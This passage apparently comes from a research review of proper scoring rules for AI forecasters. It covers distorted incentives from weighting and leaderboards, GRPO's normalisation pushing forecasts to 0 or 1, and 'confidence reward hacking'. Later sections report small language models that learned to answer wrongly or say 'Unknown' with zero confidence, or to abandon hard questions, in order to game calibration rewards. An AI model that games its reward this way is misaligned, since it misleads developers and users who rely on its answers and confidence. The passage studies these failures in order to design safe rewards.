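Hudson also tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. During training, the networks had information about how their forecasts changed a simulated user's choice. Networks trained on an ordinary score became more accurate about the actions the user took, but their accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the user's results stopped improving. With competitive scores, both accuracy and the user's results kept rising. Competition also undid manipulation that networks had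 already learned, and it worked faster when the two competing forecasts came from the same network with slight random differences than when they were identical. Hudson deliberately gave the networks a direct path to manipulation, so the experiment shows that the remedy can work but provides little evidence about how often ordinary training would produce the problem.

Other researchers have simulated several learning agents advising one decision maker. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) rewards the agents with a decision scoring rule. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) instead scores their forecasts of the decision maker's private signal, so the decision maker doesn't have to choose at random.

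### When one answer counts for more

Even a forecast with no influence on events can have a distorted score if one answer carries more weight. Suppose a "yes" counts with weight a and a "no" with weight b. The expected Brier loss is

ap(1−q)² + b(1−p)q²,

and the best report is

q = ap / (ap + b(1−p)).

The best report, q, has odds equal to the odds of the forecaster's belief, p, multiplied by a/b. If p is 0.5, a is 1 and b is 0.8, then q is 0.556. The same formula holds for every strictly proper score, because the weighted expected score is proportional to the ordinary expected score of a forecaster whose belief is q.

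Public attention can create such weights. If people examine forecasts of a financial crisis ten times as closely after a crisis as after a quiet year, a forecaster who believes the risk is 5% does best by reporting 34%. The formula also explains the 74% report in the earlier example of Good Judgment Open's daily averages, where a "yes" had a weight of 1 and a "no" 2/52.

Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, study another source of unequal weights, which is that people prefer to be paid sooner. For example, if Alice leads a best-of-three match 1–0 and the players are equally good, she has a 75% chance of winning the match. She can win it in the next game, but Bob has to win two more. If the forecaster is paid when the match ends, and values a payment after the second game 20% more than one after the third, the forecaster does best by reporting 77%.

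Forecasts of when something will happen have the same problem. Suppose an event is sure to happen within ten years and is equally likely at any moment. If a forecaster is scored by CRPS, is paid when the event occurs, and discounts the future at 10% a year, it does best by reporting a 62% chance that the event happens in the first five years, although the true chance is 50%.

Hoga and Lehmann looked for this effect in real forecasts by comparing two kinds of yes/no question on Metaculus, which awards points soon after a question resolves. They found 775 questions with a fixed resolution date, such as the date of an election, and 798 that could resolve early only as "yes", such as whether a leader would dissolve parliament before a deadline. Among forecasts of 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time for fixed-date questions and 17.1% of the time for questions that could resolve early. The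 gap remained when they compared each of 202 forecasters' own forecasts across the two kinds of question and balanced the topics. For events that happened 70% of the time, the fitted average forecast was about 70% for fixed-date questions and 79% for those that could resolve early.

Impatience may not explain all of this. To report 79% on a belief of 70%, a forecaster would have to weight a "no" less than two-thirds as heavily as a "yes", yet the average forecast horizon was only 227 days. Hoga and Lehmann doubt that a cognitive bias is responsible, because forecasts were too low on the few questions that asked whether something would *not* happen. That is evidence against a general preference for "yes", but a tendency to expect change too soon would produce the same errors.

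Payments that grow over time could offset impatience, but the organizer would need to know each forecaster's discount rate. Hoga and Lehmann prefer paying everyone on a fixed date, so that the delay is the same whether the answer is yes or no. The date can't be too far off, or forecasters will stop caring about the payment. A fixed date also doesn't stop the public from praising someone whose prediction comes true early.

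### Leaderboards that count only resolved questions

The timing of scores can matter even if an AI forecaster values late scores as much as early ones. The question "Will X happen by December?" can resolve "yes" in June, but it can't resolve "no" until December. If a leaderboard in June counts only resolved questions, a "no" has zero weight, so the forecaster's best report is 100% whenever it believes the probability of X is above zero.

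Most leaderboards mix questions with different deadlines. Suppose one has 1,000 questions of this type, each with a 30% chance of "yes", and half the deadlines have passed. In the other half, 40% of the events that will happen have happened already. The leaderboard counts 560 questions, of which 210, or 37.5%, resolved "yes", so an honest forecaster appears to have underestimated the chances. The table shows expected Brier scores, where lower is better.

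| Report | Score now | Score once every deadline has passed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% on every question | 0.240 | 0.210 |
| 37.5% on every question | 0.234 | 0.216 |
| 30% if the deadline falls before the count, otherwise 100% | 0.188 | 0.455 |

The forecaster with the best score now will end up with by far the worst. The distortion is largest for the newest forecasts, because few of their deadlines have passed and early "yes" answers make up more of what can be scored. It shrinks as deadlines pass, but a developer may already have used the early results to choose or train a model.

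Adding questions that can resolve early only as "no", such as whether a ceasefire will last until December, doesn't restore honest incentives. The average may look balanced, but a forecaster can tell the two kinds of question apart and raise its reports on one while lowering them on the other. The remedy is to count each question only after its deadline, even if the answer was known months earlier. Hoga and Lehmann applied this rule to their own data to avoid what they call a "surprisingly early bias".

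## What happens when a proper score is used to train a model?

Under a strictly proper score, a model earns the highest average reward by reporting the best probability it can get from its input. Training produces such reports only if each update moves the model towards better-scoring reports and the model tries enough different reports to find the best ones. Common training methods can fail to meet either condition.

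### One training step

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical setup. One question is whether the Trump administration will announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026. The forecast date is January 15, so the model sees only news published by then. Eight times, it reasons in writing and then gives a probability. The answers differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A separate system uses later articles to determine what happened, and the training program scores all eight probabilities against that outcome.

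The program then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward to get the advantage, which is positive for forecasts that beat the average. An update makes every word of the above-average answers slightly more likely and every word of the below-average answers less likely. This includes the reasoning, so training also reinforces a bad argument that happened to lead to a good forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) warns that models may learn to rationalize outcomes as a result.

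The method is a form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematics problems, where some answers in a group can be right and others wrong. When the answers are forecasts of an event, they are all scored against the same outcome, so if the event happens, the highest reported probability gets the most reinforcement, however overconfident it was. Honest reports do best only on average, over many questions.

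Suppose an event has a 0.3 chance of happening, the model's four forecasts are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the reward is the negative Brier score.

| Report | Advantage if it happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Average | Average after dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.205 | 0.095 | 0.005 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | −0.055 | 0.045 | 0.015 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 0.075 | −0.025 | 0.005 | −0.07 |
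| 0.5 | 0.185 | −0.115 | −0.025 | −0.64 |

On average, the honest report of 0.3 has the largest advantage. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that subtracting the average reward of a group of G forecasts multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G, which shrinks it without changing its direction.

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This keeps updates similar in size across questions. But the last column shows that the division also causes 0.2 to get more reinforcement than 0.3.

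### How the division undoes a proper score

A first-order calculation, which treats the reports in a group as close together, shows where this leads. Suppose the reports average q, with a standard deviation of s, and the event has probability π. Under the Brier score, a report slightly above the average, at q + d, has an advantage of about 2(1−q)d if the event happens and −2qd if it doesn't. On average that is

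π·2(1−q)d − (1−π)·2qd = 2(π − q)d.

Moving the reported probability q toward the true probability π improves the expected score, so training raises q when it is below π, lowers it when it is above π, and stops changing it when the two are equal.

The standard deviation of the rewards is about 2(1−q)s if the event happens and 2qs if it doesn't. Dividing by it turns the two advantages into d/s and −d/s, and the average becomes

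(2π − 1)d/s.

The push no longer depends on what the model currently reports. If π is 0.7, the upward push is as strong at a report of 0.95 as at 0.5, so the report keeps rising until it reaches 1. If π is below one half, the report falls to 0. The log score and any other smooth, strictly proper score give the same result, because the division removes the size of the reward's slope and keeps only its sign. Training on absolute error also gives a constant push, because expected absolute error falls at the rate 2π − 1 as the report rises. A developer who uses the Brier score but leaves the division in place is therefore, to this approximation, training on absolute error.

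We can also describe this distortion as unequal weights on "yes" and "no". Ye and colleagues show that, in large groups, the division weights each outcome by the inverse of the rewards' standard deviation under that outcome. When reports are near q, the weights on "yes" and "no" are in the ratio q to 1 − q. If π is 0.7 and the model already reports 0.7, the best report under these weights is 0.84. Once the model reports 0.84, the weights shift and the best report becomes 0.93.

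The calculation is exact for groups of two. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that the division in such groups keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. The calculation is unreliable when the reports are spread widely. If the reports are all identical, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

With three or more outcomes, the division can make the wrong outcome look most likely instead of exaggerating the forecast. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rewards vary twice as much when the first outcome happens as when either of the others does. The division then pushes the model toward reporting about 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27.

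### What happened in experiments

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) tested the division on artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own chance of a "yes". A very simple model learned which of 99 values between 0.01 and 0.99 to report for each category, with the log score as its reward. With the division, it learned to report 0.01 for every category with a chance below one half and 0.99 for every category with a chance above one half. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. Accuracy was 75% in both cases, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

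They then trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict whether disturbing a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. PPO and RLOO, two other training methods without the division, also gave well-calibrated forecasts.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had already encountered this problem with real events in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They used the Brier score to train a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. In one answer, it described an outcome's probability as "extremely low, almost zero" and then reported 0.000. Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were in those two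 tenths. Some events are close to certain, so these shares don't measure calibration, but forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 are hard to justify.

Their explanation was that the division removes an asymmetry in the score, which normally rises a little for a correct but overconfident forecast and falls a lot for a wrong one. The calculation supports this. Near a report of 0.9, going higher by d raises the score by 0.2d if the event happens and lowers it by 1.8d if it doesn't, and the division makes these two changes equal in size. By the same calculation, nearly all reports should eventually reach 0 or 1, but about 60% of theirs stayed between 10% and 90%. They trained for a single pass through the questions, with a small penalty for changing the model too fast, so the reports were probably still moving toward 0 or 1 when training ended.

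The researchers used a single pass because they found that repeated passes caused severe overfitting. A model that trains on a question again can memorize the outcome, and the best report for a memorized outcome is 0 or 1.

Removing the division caused some answers to switch between English and Chinese or break down into gibberish, so the researchers added penalties for foreign-language passages, nonsense and missing explanations. A model trained without the division on an enlarged set of about 110,000 questions had a Brier score of 0.192 and an ECE of 0.054 on 1,265 later questions, compared with 0.215 and 0.089 for the untrained model. The market price was still much more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.151.

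By 2026 Turtel and colleagues were leaving out the division from the start, for a more general reason. They argued that dividing makes the strength of the learning signal depend on which forecasts the model happened to sample, when the scoring rule alone should set it. They also dropped the usual penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model (the KL penalty), because it trades forecast quality against staying close to that copy.

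Ye and colleagues ran the comparison on a larger model that forecasts events with several possible outcomes. The table gives many-option Brier scores, where lower is better. The untrained model scored 0.731.

| Reward | With the division | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 |

Training with the division left the model worse than no training, mostly because its calibration got worse. Top-1 accuracy didn't differ significantly. Under the Brier reward, the division also produced more unusable answers, 121 out of 3,188 compared with 3 without it. But unusable answers can't be the main cause of the gap in scores, because the gap was just as large under the log reward, where the counts were 10 with the division and 13 without it.

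### Five proper rewards compared

Once the division is gone, a designer still has to pick a proper score. In August 2026 Turtel and colleagues compared five of them on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing, all resolving 7 to 90 days after the forecast. Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company that develops forecasting models, and its software generated the questions from news.

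The rewards were the log, Brier and spherical scores and two "beta" scores, which a designer builds by choosing the curvature at each probability. The curvature is highest near 0.125 for Beta(2,8) and at 0.5 for Beta(8,8). Beta(8,8) has about 1,300 times less curvature at 0.1 than at 0.5, so it hardly penalizes a mistake about an unlikely event.

| Reward | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score | ECE | AUC (higher is better) | Average answer, in tokens |
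|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | −0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | −0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| No training | −0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

All five rewards improved the Brier score by more than chance would explain. For comparison, always reporting 28.5%, the share of test events that happened, would score 0.204. Beta(8,8) did worst, probably because most of the events were unlikely and that reward depends little on how accurate a model's probabilities are for unlikely events.

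The ranking of the other four is not reliable. The table comes from one training run per reward, with five forecasts for each test question. With only one forecast per question, Beta(2,8) had the best Brier score, log score and ECE. The researchers also ran the log and Brier rewards three times each. The average Brier score was 0.1651 for the log reward and 0.1662 for the Brier reward, which reverses their order in the table. Brier scores for runs with the same reward differed by up to 0.005, about ten times the gap between these two rewards in the table. The average AUC was identical. The log reward still had a lower average ECE, 0.043 against 0.066, but its worst run was less well calibrated than the best run with the Brier reward.

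The two models differed more consistently in the kind of error they made. A statistical model divided each forecaster's errors into bias (forecasts too high or too low overall), lack of information about the outcome, and noise (variation unrelated to the outcome). Training with the Brier reward produced more informative forecasts, while training with the log reward produced less noisy ones, and this pattern held in the repeated runs. Averaging several forecasts or taking their median removes noise, so it should help the Brier-trained model more. Taking the median of five forecasts improved the Brier-trained model's Brier score from 0.165 to 0.161 and the log-trained model's from 0.165 to 0.163.

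How the scoring code handles extreme probabilities also affects whether the rule is strictly proper. Turtel and colleagues clipped every report to between 0.1% and 99.9% before scoring it, which leaves the rule proper but not strictly proper at the extremes. For their log reward, Ye and colleagues instead raised the probability given to the actual outcome to 0.1% whenever it was lower, and they prove that this makes the reward improper.

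Training also needs a reward for answers without a readable probability. Turtel and colleagues gave these answers −8 under the log score, −1 under the Brier and beta scores, and 0 under the spherical score, each no higher than the reward for the worst valid forecast. With a milder penalty, a model could get a higher reward by giving an unreadable answer on questions it usually gets badly wrong. At most 0.27% of test answers were unreadable.

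### Missing information and misreporting

In both studies by Turtel and colleagues, the researchers supplied the news the model saw. A forecaster that does its own research can score badly because it didn't find the right evidence, or because it inferred the wrong probability from what it found. Ye and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper score, the expected shortfall is the sum of an information gap and a reporting gap.

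Suppose a full search would justify a forecast of 0.9 or 0.3, with equal probability. A model that stops early can't tell which, so its evidence justifies 0.6, but it reports 0.8. The expected Brier loss is 0.15 after a full search, 0.24 for an honest report of 0.6, and 0.28 for reporting 0.8. The information gap is the first difference, 0.09, and the reporting gap is the second, 0.04. The reporting gap includes poor reasoning as well as misstatement, because it is the loss relative to the best probability obtainable from the evidence.

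AlphaBet, a system from October 2026, trains GLM-4.5-Air to search an archive of dated news, read articles, run calculations and report probabilities. The model does this on several dates before each event resolves, and each forecast gets its own Brier reward. Training used 1,028 Polymarket events and 3,965 forecast dates. On 230 later events, the many-option Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, about level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.624. Training on one date per event reached only 0.668.

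To see which gap had shrunk, the researchers saved the articles that each version of the model had found and gave them to models that couldn't search.

| Model making the forecast | With the untrained model's articles | With AlphaBet's articles | With no articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained GLM-4.5-Air | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| AlphaBet | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
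| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |

All four models did better with AlphaBet's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016, so training had improved the search in a way that other models could use. Better reporting mattered more, since changing which model read the same articles accounted for 0.060 of the 0.074 improvement from the top left cell to AlphaBet with its own articles. AlphaBet was also 0.035 better with no articles, so much of what it learned was how to set sensible probabilities with little information.

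### When models don't find the honest report

Dividing by the standard deviation creates a false incentive, and more training makes the forecasts worse. A model can also forecast badly even when honest reports would earn the best reward, because training hasn't produced them. In that case, more data or more varied reports can help, while a different proper score may not.

One cause is the noise in single outcomes. Suppose an event has a 0.3 chance and the model reports about 0.4. On average, the Brier score pushes the report down by 0.2, toward 0.3. But a single outcome pushes it up by 1.2 if the event happens and down by 0.8 if it doesn't. It takes about 21 such questions for the standard deviation of the average push to fall to 0.2, the same size as the expected push.

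In an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) trained small models on outcomes and found that they settled on 50% for every question. This gives a Brier score of 0.25. Incentives don't explain it, since a model with any skill could score better. Levy attributed the result to noise and tested this explanation on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. When the reward compared the model's answer with the correct number, about 75% of answers were right after 512 problems. When the reward instead compared it with a random draw of 0 or 100, with the correct number as the percentage chance of drawing 100, about 65% were right. This was slightly fewer than when the model was rewarded only for correct formatting.

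Levy kept the division in these experiments, but expressed regret about it in a note added in October 2026, saying it weakens the results. The division would push answers towards 0 or 100, so it may account for part of the harm in the mathematics test, but it doesn't explain forecasts stuck at 50%. Levy had more success using Polymarket prices as the target instead of outcomes. This removes most of the noise, but it teaches a model to match the market, including the market's mistakes.

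Another cause is that models try too few confidence values. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, asked three models how confident they were in their answers to mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and the models gave high values to wrong answers too. Training with a reward that combined correctness with a Brier term lowered expected calibration error (ECE), but the model kept using a few high values.

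The training update for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model already outputs it. Suppose the right confidence is 0.6, and a model outputs 0.9 in 99% of its answers and 0.6 in the other 1%. The update towards 0.6 is then 25 times smaller than if the model output each value half the time. With eight answers per question, 0.6 would appear on only about 8% of questions, and a value the model never outputs gets no update.

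To address this, Wang and colleagues train the model to use a wider range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, right answers get 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, which average to 0.6 across the samples. They then fine-tune the model on equal numbers of examples for each target value. This lowered ECE under all five training methods they tried, by 1.4 to 13.7 percentage points on mathematics and by 5.1 to 30.6 on other subjects, and average accuracy rose slightly.

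*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) attributes the clustering to writing confidence as text. If a model gives the same answer a confidence of 0.5 half the time and 0.9 otherwise, its expected Brier loss is 0.04 higher than if it always gave 0.7, whether or not the answer is correct. A proper score therefore favors settling on one number for each answer. This is no reason for different answers to share a number, but in practice the trained models used the equivalent of fewer than ten values in total.

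An alternative to written confidences is to reserve two tokens in the model's vocabulary and read the confidence from their relative probability. This number can take any value between 0 and 1, and the training program can adjust it directly with a squared-error loss, without trying out different numbers. In one run on mathematics, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.094, compared with averages of 0.159 and 0.217 for two methods that train written confidences. Users could choose from 372 distinct confidence cut-offs for accepting answers, compared with 15 to 22 for the trained models that wrote their confidence out.

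Both papers tested confidence in answers to mathematics, coding and general questions, not forecasts of events. The approach should also work for event forecasts, since they are probabilities too and the outcomes are known during training. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) note in *Narrow Decision Models* that applying a proper score directly to a model's output probabilities has the same optimum as reinforcement learning, without the noise from sampling. But this trains only the final probability, so a forecaster that searches and reasons first would still need reinforcement learning for those steps.

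## Have models learned to game scores of their own confidence?

In most of the forecasts discussed so far, someone else chose the event. But many systems ask a language model a question and then ask how likely its answer is to be right, which lets the model control the event it is forecasting. It can give an answer it knows is wrong, then get a perfect score for its confidence by reporting 0%. Small language models have learned to do this in training experiments. There is much less evidence that any model does it deliberately, or that it happens in live forecasting.

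### Paying only for right answers

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model never loses by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. A random guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so its expected score is about 0.003, compared with zero for "I don't know".

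Scoring models on accuracy alone also influences which models and methods developers adopt. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. One, o4-mini, answered almost all the questions and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but o4-mini still had slightly higher accuracy. The paper also tests having a model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagree. This reduced errors in all four leading models tested, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

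Kalai and colleagues also show that a model trained to imitate text will invent facts before anyone scores its answers, so scoring isn't the only cause of false answers. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used a right-or-wrong reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. When asked for its confidence after training, the model nearly always reported between 90% and 100%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37, which is what a model that is right 63% of the time would get by always claiming certainty. The untrained model had a worse ECE of 0.53 because it was wrong more often. On six other sets of questions, training barely changed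 accuracy but raised the ECE from 0.40 to 0.46.

This overconfidence isn't gaming, because the model didn't have to state its confidence during training and so couldn't have gained any reward by exaggerating it. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report a similar change in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, where Qwen3-8B's average confidence on competition mathematics rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. They attribute the rise to training that concentrates a model on a single way of answering each question. A right-or-wrong reward doesn't prevent this narrowing, but it doesn't require it either, since a model that varied among correct answers would receive the same reward.

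### Adding a score for confidence

Damani and colleagues' remedy is to pay one point for a right answer and subtract the Brier loss on the stated confidence. Write p for the chance that the answer is right and q for the confidence the model reports. The reward is 1 − (1−q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, so the expected reward is

p − [p(1−p) + (q−p)²] = p² − (q−p)².

The best report is q = p, which earns p². Since p² rises with p, a model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For example, honest confidence earns 0.36 on an answer with a 60% chance of being right and 0.09 on one with a 30% chance.

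The log score is strictly proper too, but it fails here. If the reward is one point for a right answer plus the log score, the expected reward for honest confidence is

p + p·log p + (1−p)·log(1−p).

The last two terms are the negative of the entropy, which measures how uncertain the outcome is. A model can remove that uncertainty by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong. If it also reports a confidence of 0, it earns zero under either reward.

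| Chance of being right | Expected reward with Brier | Expected reward with log |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

With the log score, an honest attempt has a negative expected reward when the chance of being right is below about 0.65, so the model does better by giving up.

In effect, the log reward favors abstaining unless the model is at least 65% confident. That might suit some users, since many would rather read "I don't know" than a wrong answer. But the 65% threshold is a by-product of adding one point to a natural logarithm, not a deliberate choice.

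### From a toy task to real questions

Damani and colleagues tested the prediction on an artificial task. A model sees zero to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities, and must predict the next draw and state its confidence. It can also give an invalid answer, −1, with a confidence of 0. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 of these questions with each reward.

With the Brier reward, the model named the right option 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. With the log reward, it gave the invalid answer on nearly every question. Its accuracy was zero, but its Brier score and ECE were both a perfect 0.00, so someone who looked only at those two measures would have preferred the log-reward model.

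The task makes giving up unusually attractive. If all sets of probabilities are equally likely, even five identical draws justify only 60% confidence in the next one, so under the log reward the model should give up on every question. The prompt also told the model that it could answer −1 with confidence 0 if it was really unsure. The experiment shows that the reward can make a model take this option every time, but the model didn't have to discover it by itself.

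The log reward did not cause a collapse on HotpotQA. The table compares models trained with different rewards, and its last two columns show averages over the six other sets of questions.

| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other accuracy | Other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
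| Correctness and log | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |
| Brier only | 0% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |

The last row shows the result of training without a reward for correct answers. Damani and colleagues took the model they had already trained for accuracy and continued training it with the Brier score alone. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

The HotpotQA model trained with the log reward showed no sign of hacking, but the test could have missed some. Two thirds of the training questions were missing one or both of the necessary paragraphs, while the test questions in the table had both. A model that had learned to give up only when a paragraph was missing would still have done well on the test.

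The Brier reward also improved calibration on mathematics problems, where the ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.26 under the correctness-only reward. Accuracy was 72.7% instead of 72.9%. Calibration improved in two other models as well, although Qwen3-8B's ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23. Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

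### Which rewards a model can hack

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this behavior *confidence reward hacking*: a model answers wrongly on purpose, or abstains, so that a low confidence will be accurate. They work out which rewards encourage it. A reward consists of two formulas, f(q) for a right answer with confidence q and g(q) for a wrong one. It is safe if it meets three conditions:

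- As the reported confidence rises, the reward for a right answer never falls and the reward for a wrong answer never rises.
- The reward is proper, so no report has a higher expected reward than honest confidence.
- The expected reward for honest confidence never falls as the chance of being right rises.

Proper scores lack the third condition. Every proper score comes from a convex curve G(p), the expected score for an honest report. To prevent hacking, this curve must also never slope downwards. Its slope at p is f(p) − g(p), the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one at that confidence. This difference never shrinks as confidence rises, so a designer only needs to check that, at a confidence close to zero, the reward for a right answer is at least as large as the reward for a wrong one.

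Correctness minus the Brier loss gives a model no reason to answer wrong on purpose, but only barely, since right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. If the Brier loss is doubled, a right answer at zero confidence earns −1, and a model whose chance of being right is below one half would earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. The log score has the same problem no matter how many points a right answer earns, because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero.

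The convex curve also means that partial effort is never the only best choice. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right if it tries, and can lower that chance by any amount by sometimes answering with gibberish. A convex curve is highest at one end of any range, so the model does best either by trying its hardest or by giving up completely.

Tan and colleagues also show that this theory covers an earlier proposal by Kalai and colleagues to penalize wrong answers and let models abstain. In a quiz with threshold t, a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t). If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 75%.

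Suppose a model states its confidence q once, and a program uses it to play many such quizzes with different thresholds, submitting the model's answer when q is above the threshold and abstaining otherwise. If all thresholds between 0 and 1 count equally, the total reward is q for a right answer and q + log(1−q) for a wrong one. If each threshold t has weight 2(1−t) instead, the total is exactly Damani and colleagues' reward. Every safe reward is a weighted total of this kind plus two constants, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, where the constant for right answers is at least as large as the one for wrong answers.

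This also explains why these rewards are safe. In each quiz, abstaining scores zero, and answering has a higher expected score when the answer is more likely to be right. A better answer therefore can't lower the best possible expected total.

The choice of weights still affects the errors that remain after training. Some safe rewards penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others do the reverse. Honest confidence is the best report under all of them, but training is imperfect in practice. In most of Tan and colleagues' experiments, models ended up more overconfident under rewards that penalized overconfidence less.

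### Hacking on ordinary questions

Tan and colleagues then looked for hacking on existing sets of questions. They trained three small models and tested Qwen 2.5 3B most fully. The table shows that model's accuracy on hard problems from BigMath and medium problems from DeepMath, both mathematics collections, and on easy and hard questions from a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed. "Equal thresholds" is the reward that counts all the quizzes equally.

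| Reward | Safe? | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, medium | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Yes | 32.3% | 39.4% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | Yes | 31.2% | 38.0% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Equal thresholds | Yes | 31.7% | 22.6% | 61.1% | 19.2% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier | No | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log | No | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |

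On the altered HotpotQA questions, the doubled Brier loss cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The theory predicts this pattern if the model gives up mainly where it expects to fail. The log reward, which favors giving up over a wider range, lowered accuracy more on both easy and hard questions. On the original HotpotQA questions, neither reward lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point. Training on the Brier or log score alone reduced accuracy to almost zero on every set.

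Selective hacking is harder to notice than a collapse because the model's overall accuracy may still rise during training. The model improves on easy questions while it learns to abandon the hard ones.

Some results don't fit the theory well. Under the doubled Brier loss, the theory predicts that the model will give up on most hard BigMath problems, since it solves only about a third of them, but its accuracy barely changed. One possible reason is that it solves some of those problems almost every time and others almost never. Giving up on the second kind would hardly lower its accuracy. The hackable rewards also wiped out the model's accuracy on DeepMath's easy problems, about 53% of which it could otherwise solve. Tan and colleagues leave open when hacking appears.

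A fall in accuracy doesn't by itself prove hacking. On DeepMath's medium problems, accuracy was 39.4% with a reward for correctness alone but 22.6% with the equal-threshold reward, even though the equal-threshold reward gives no incentive to answer wrongly. More direct evidence is that, by the end of training with rewards it could hack, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

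Shrinking the log score makes it nearly safe. Tan and colleagues multiplied it by about 0.19 before adding it to the point for correctness. The model could then gain by giving up only if it was very unlikely to be right, and accuracy stayed close to what it was when the model was rewarded for correctness alone. Restricting reported confidences to between 0.5% and 99.5% removes the remaining incentive to give up.

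### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

In March 2026, Ma and colleagues argued that even with a safe reward, training for calibration interferes with training for accuracy whenever a model is overconfident. Suppose such a model gives several answers to the same question with different confidences, and the confident answers are more often right. To become better calibrated, the model must lower its average confidence. It can do this by giving the confident answers less often, which also makes it less accurate.

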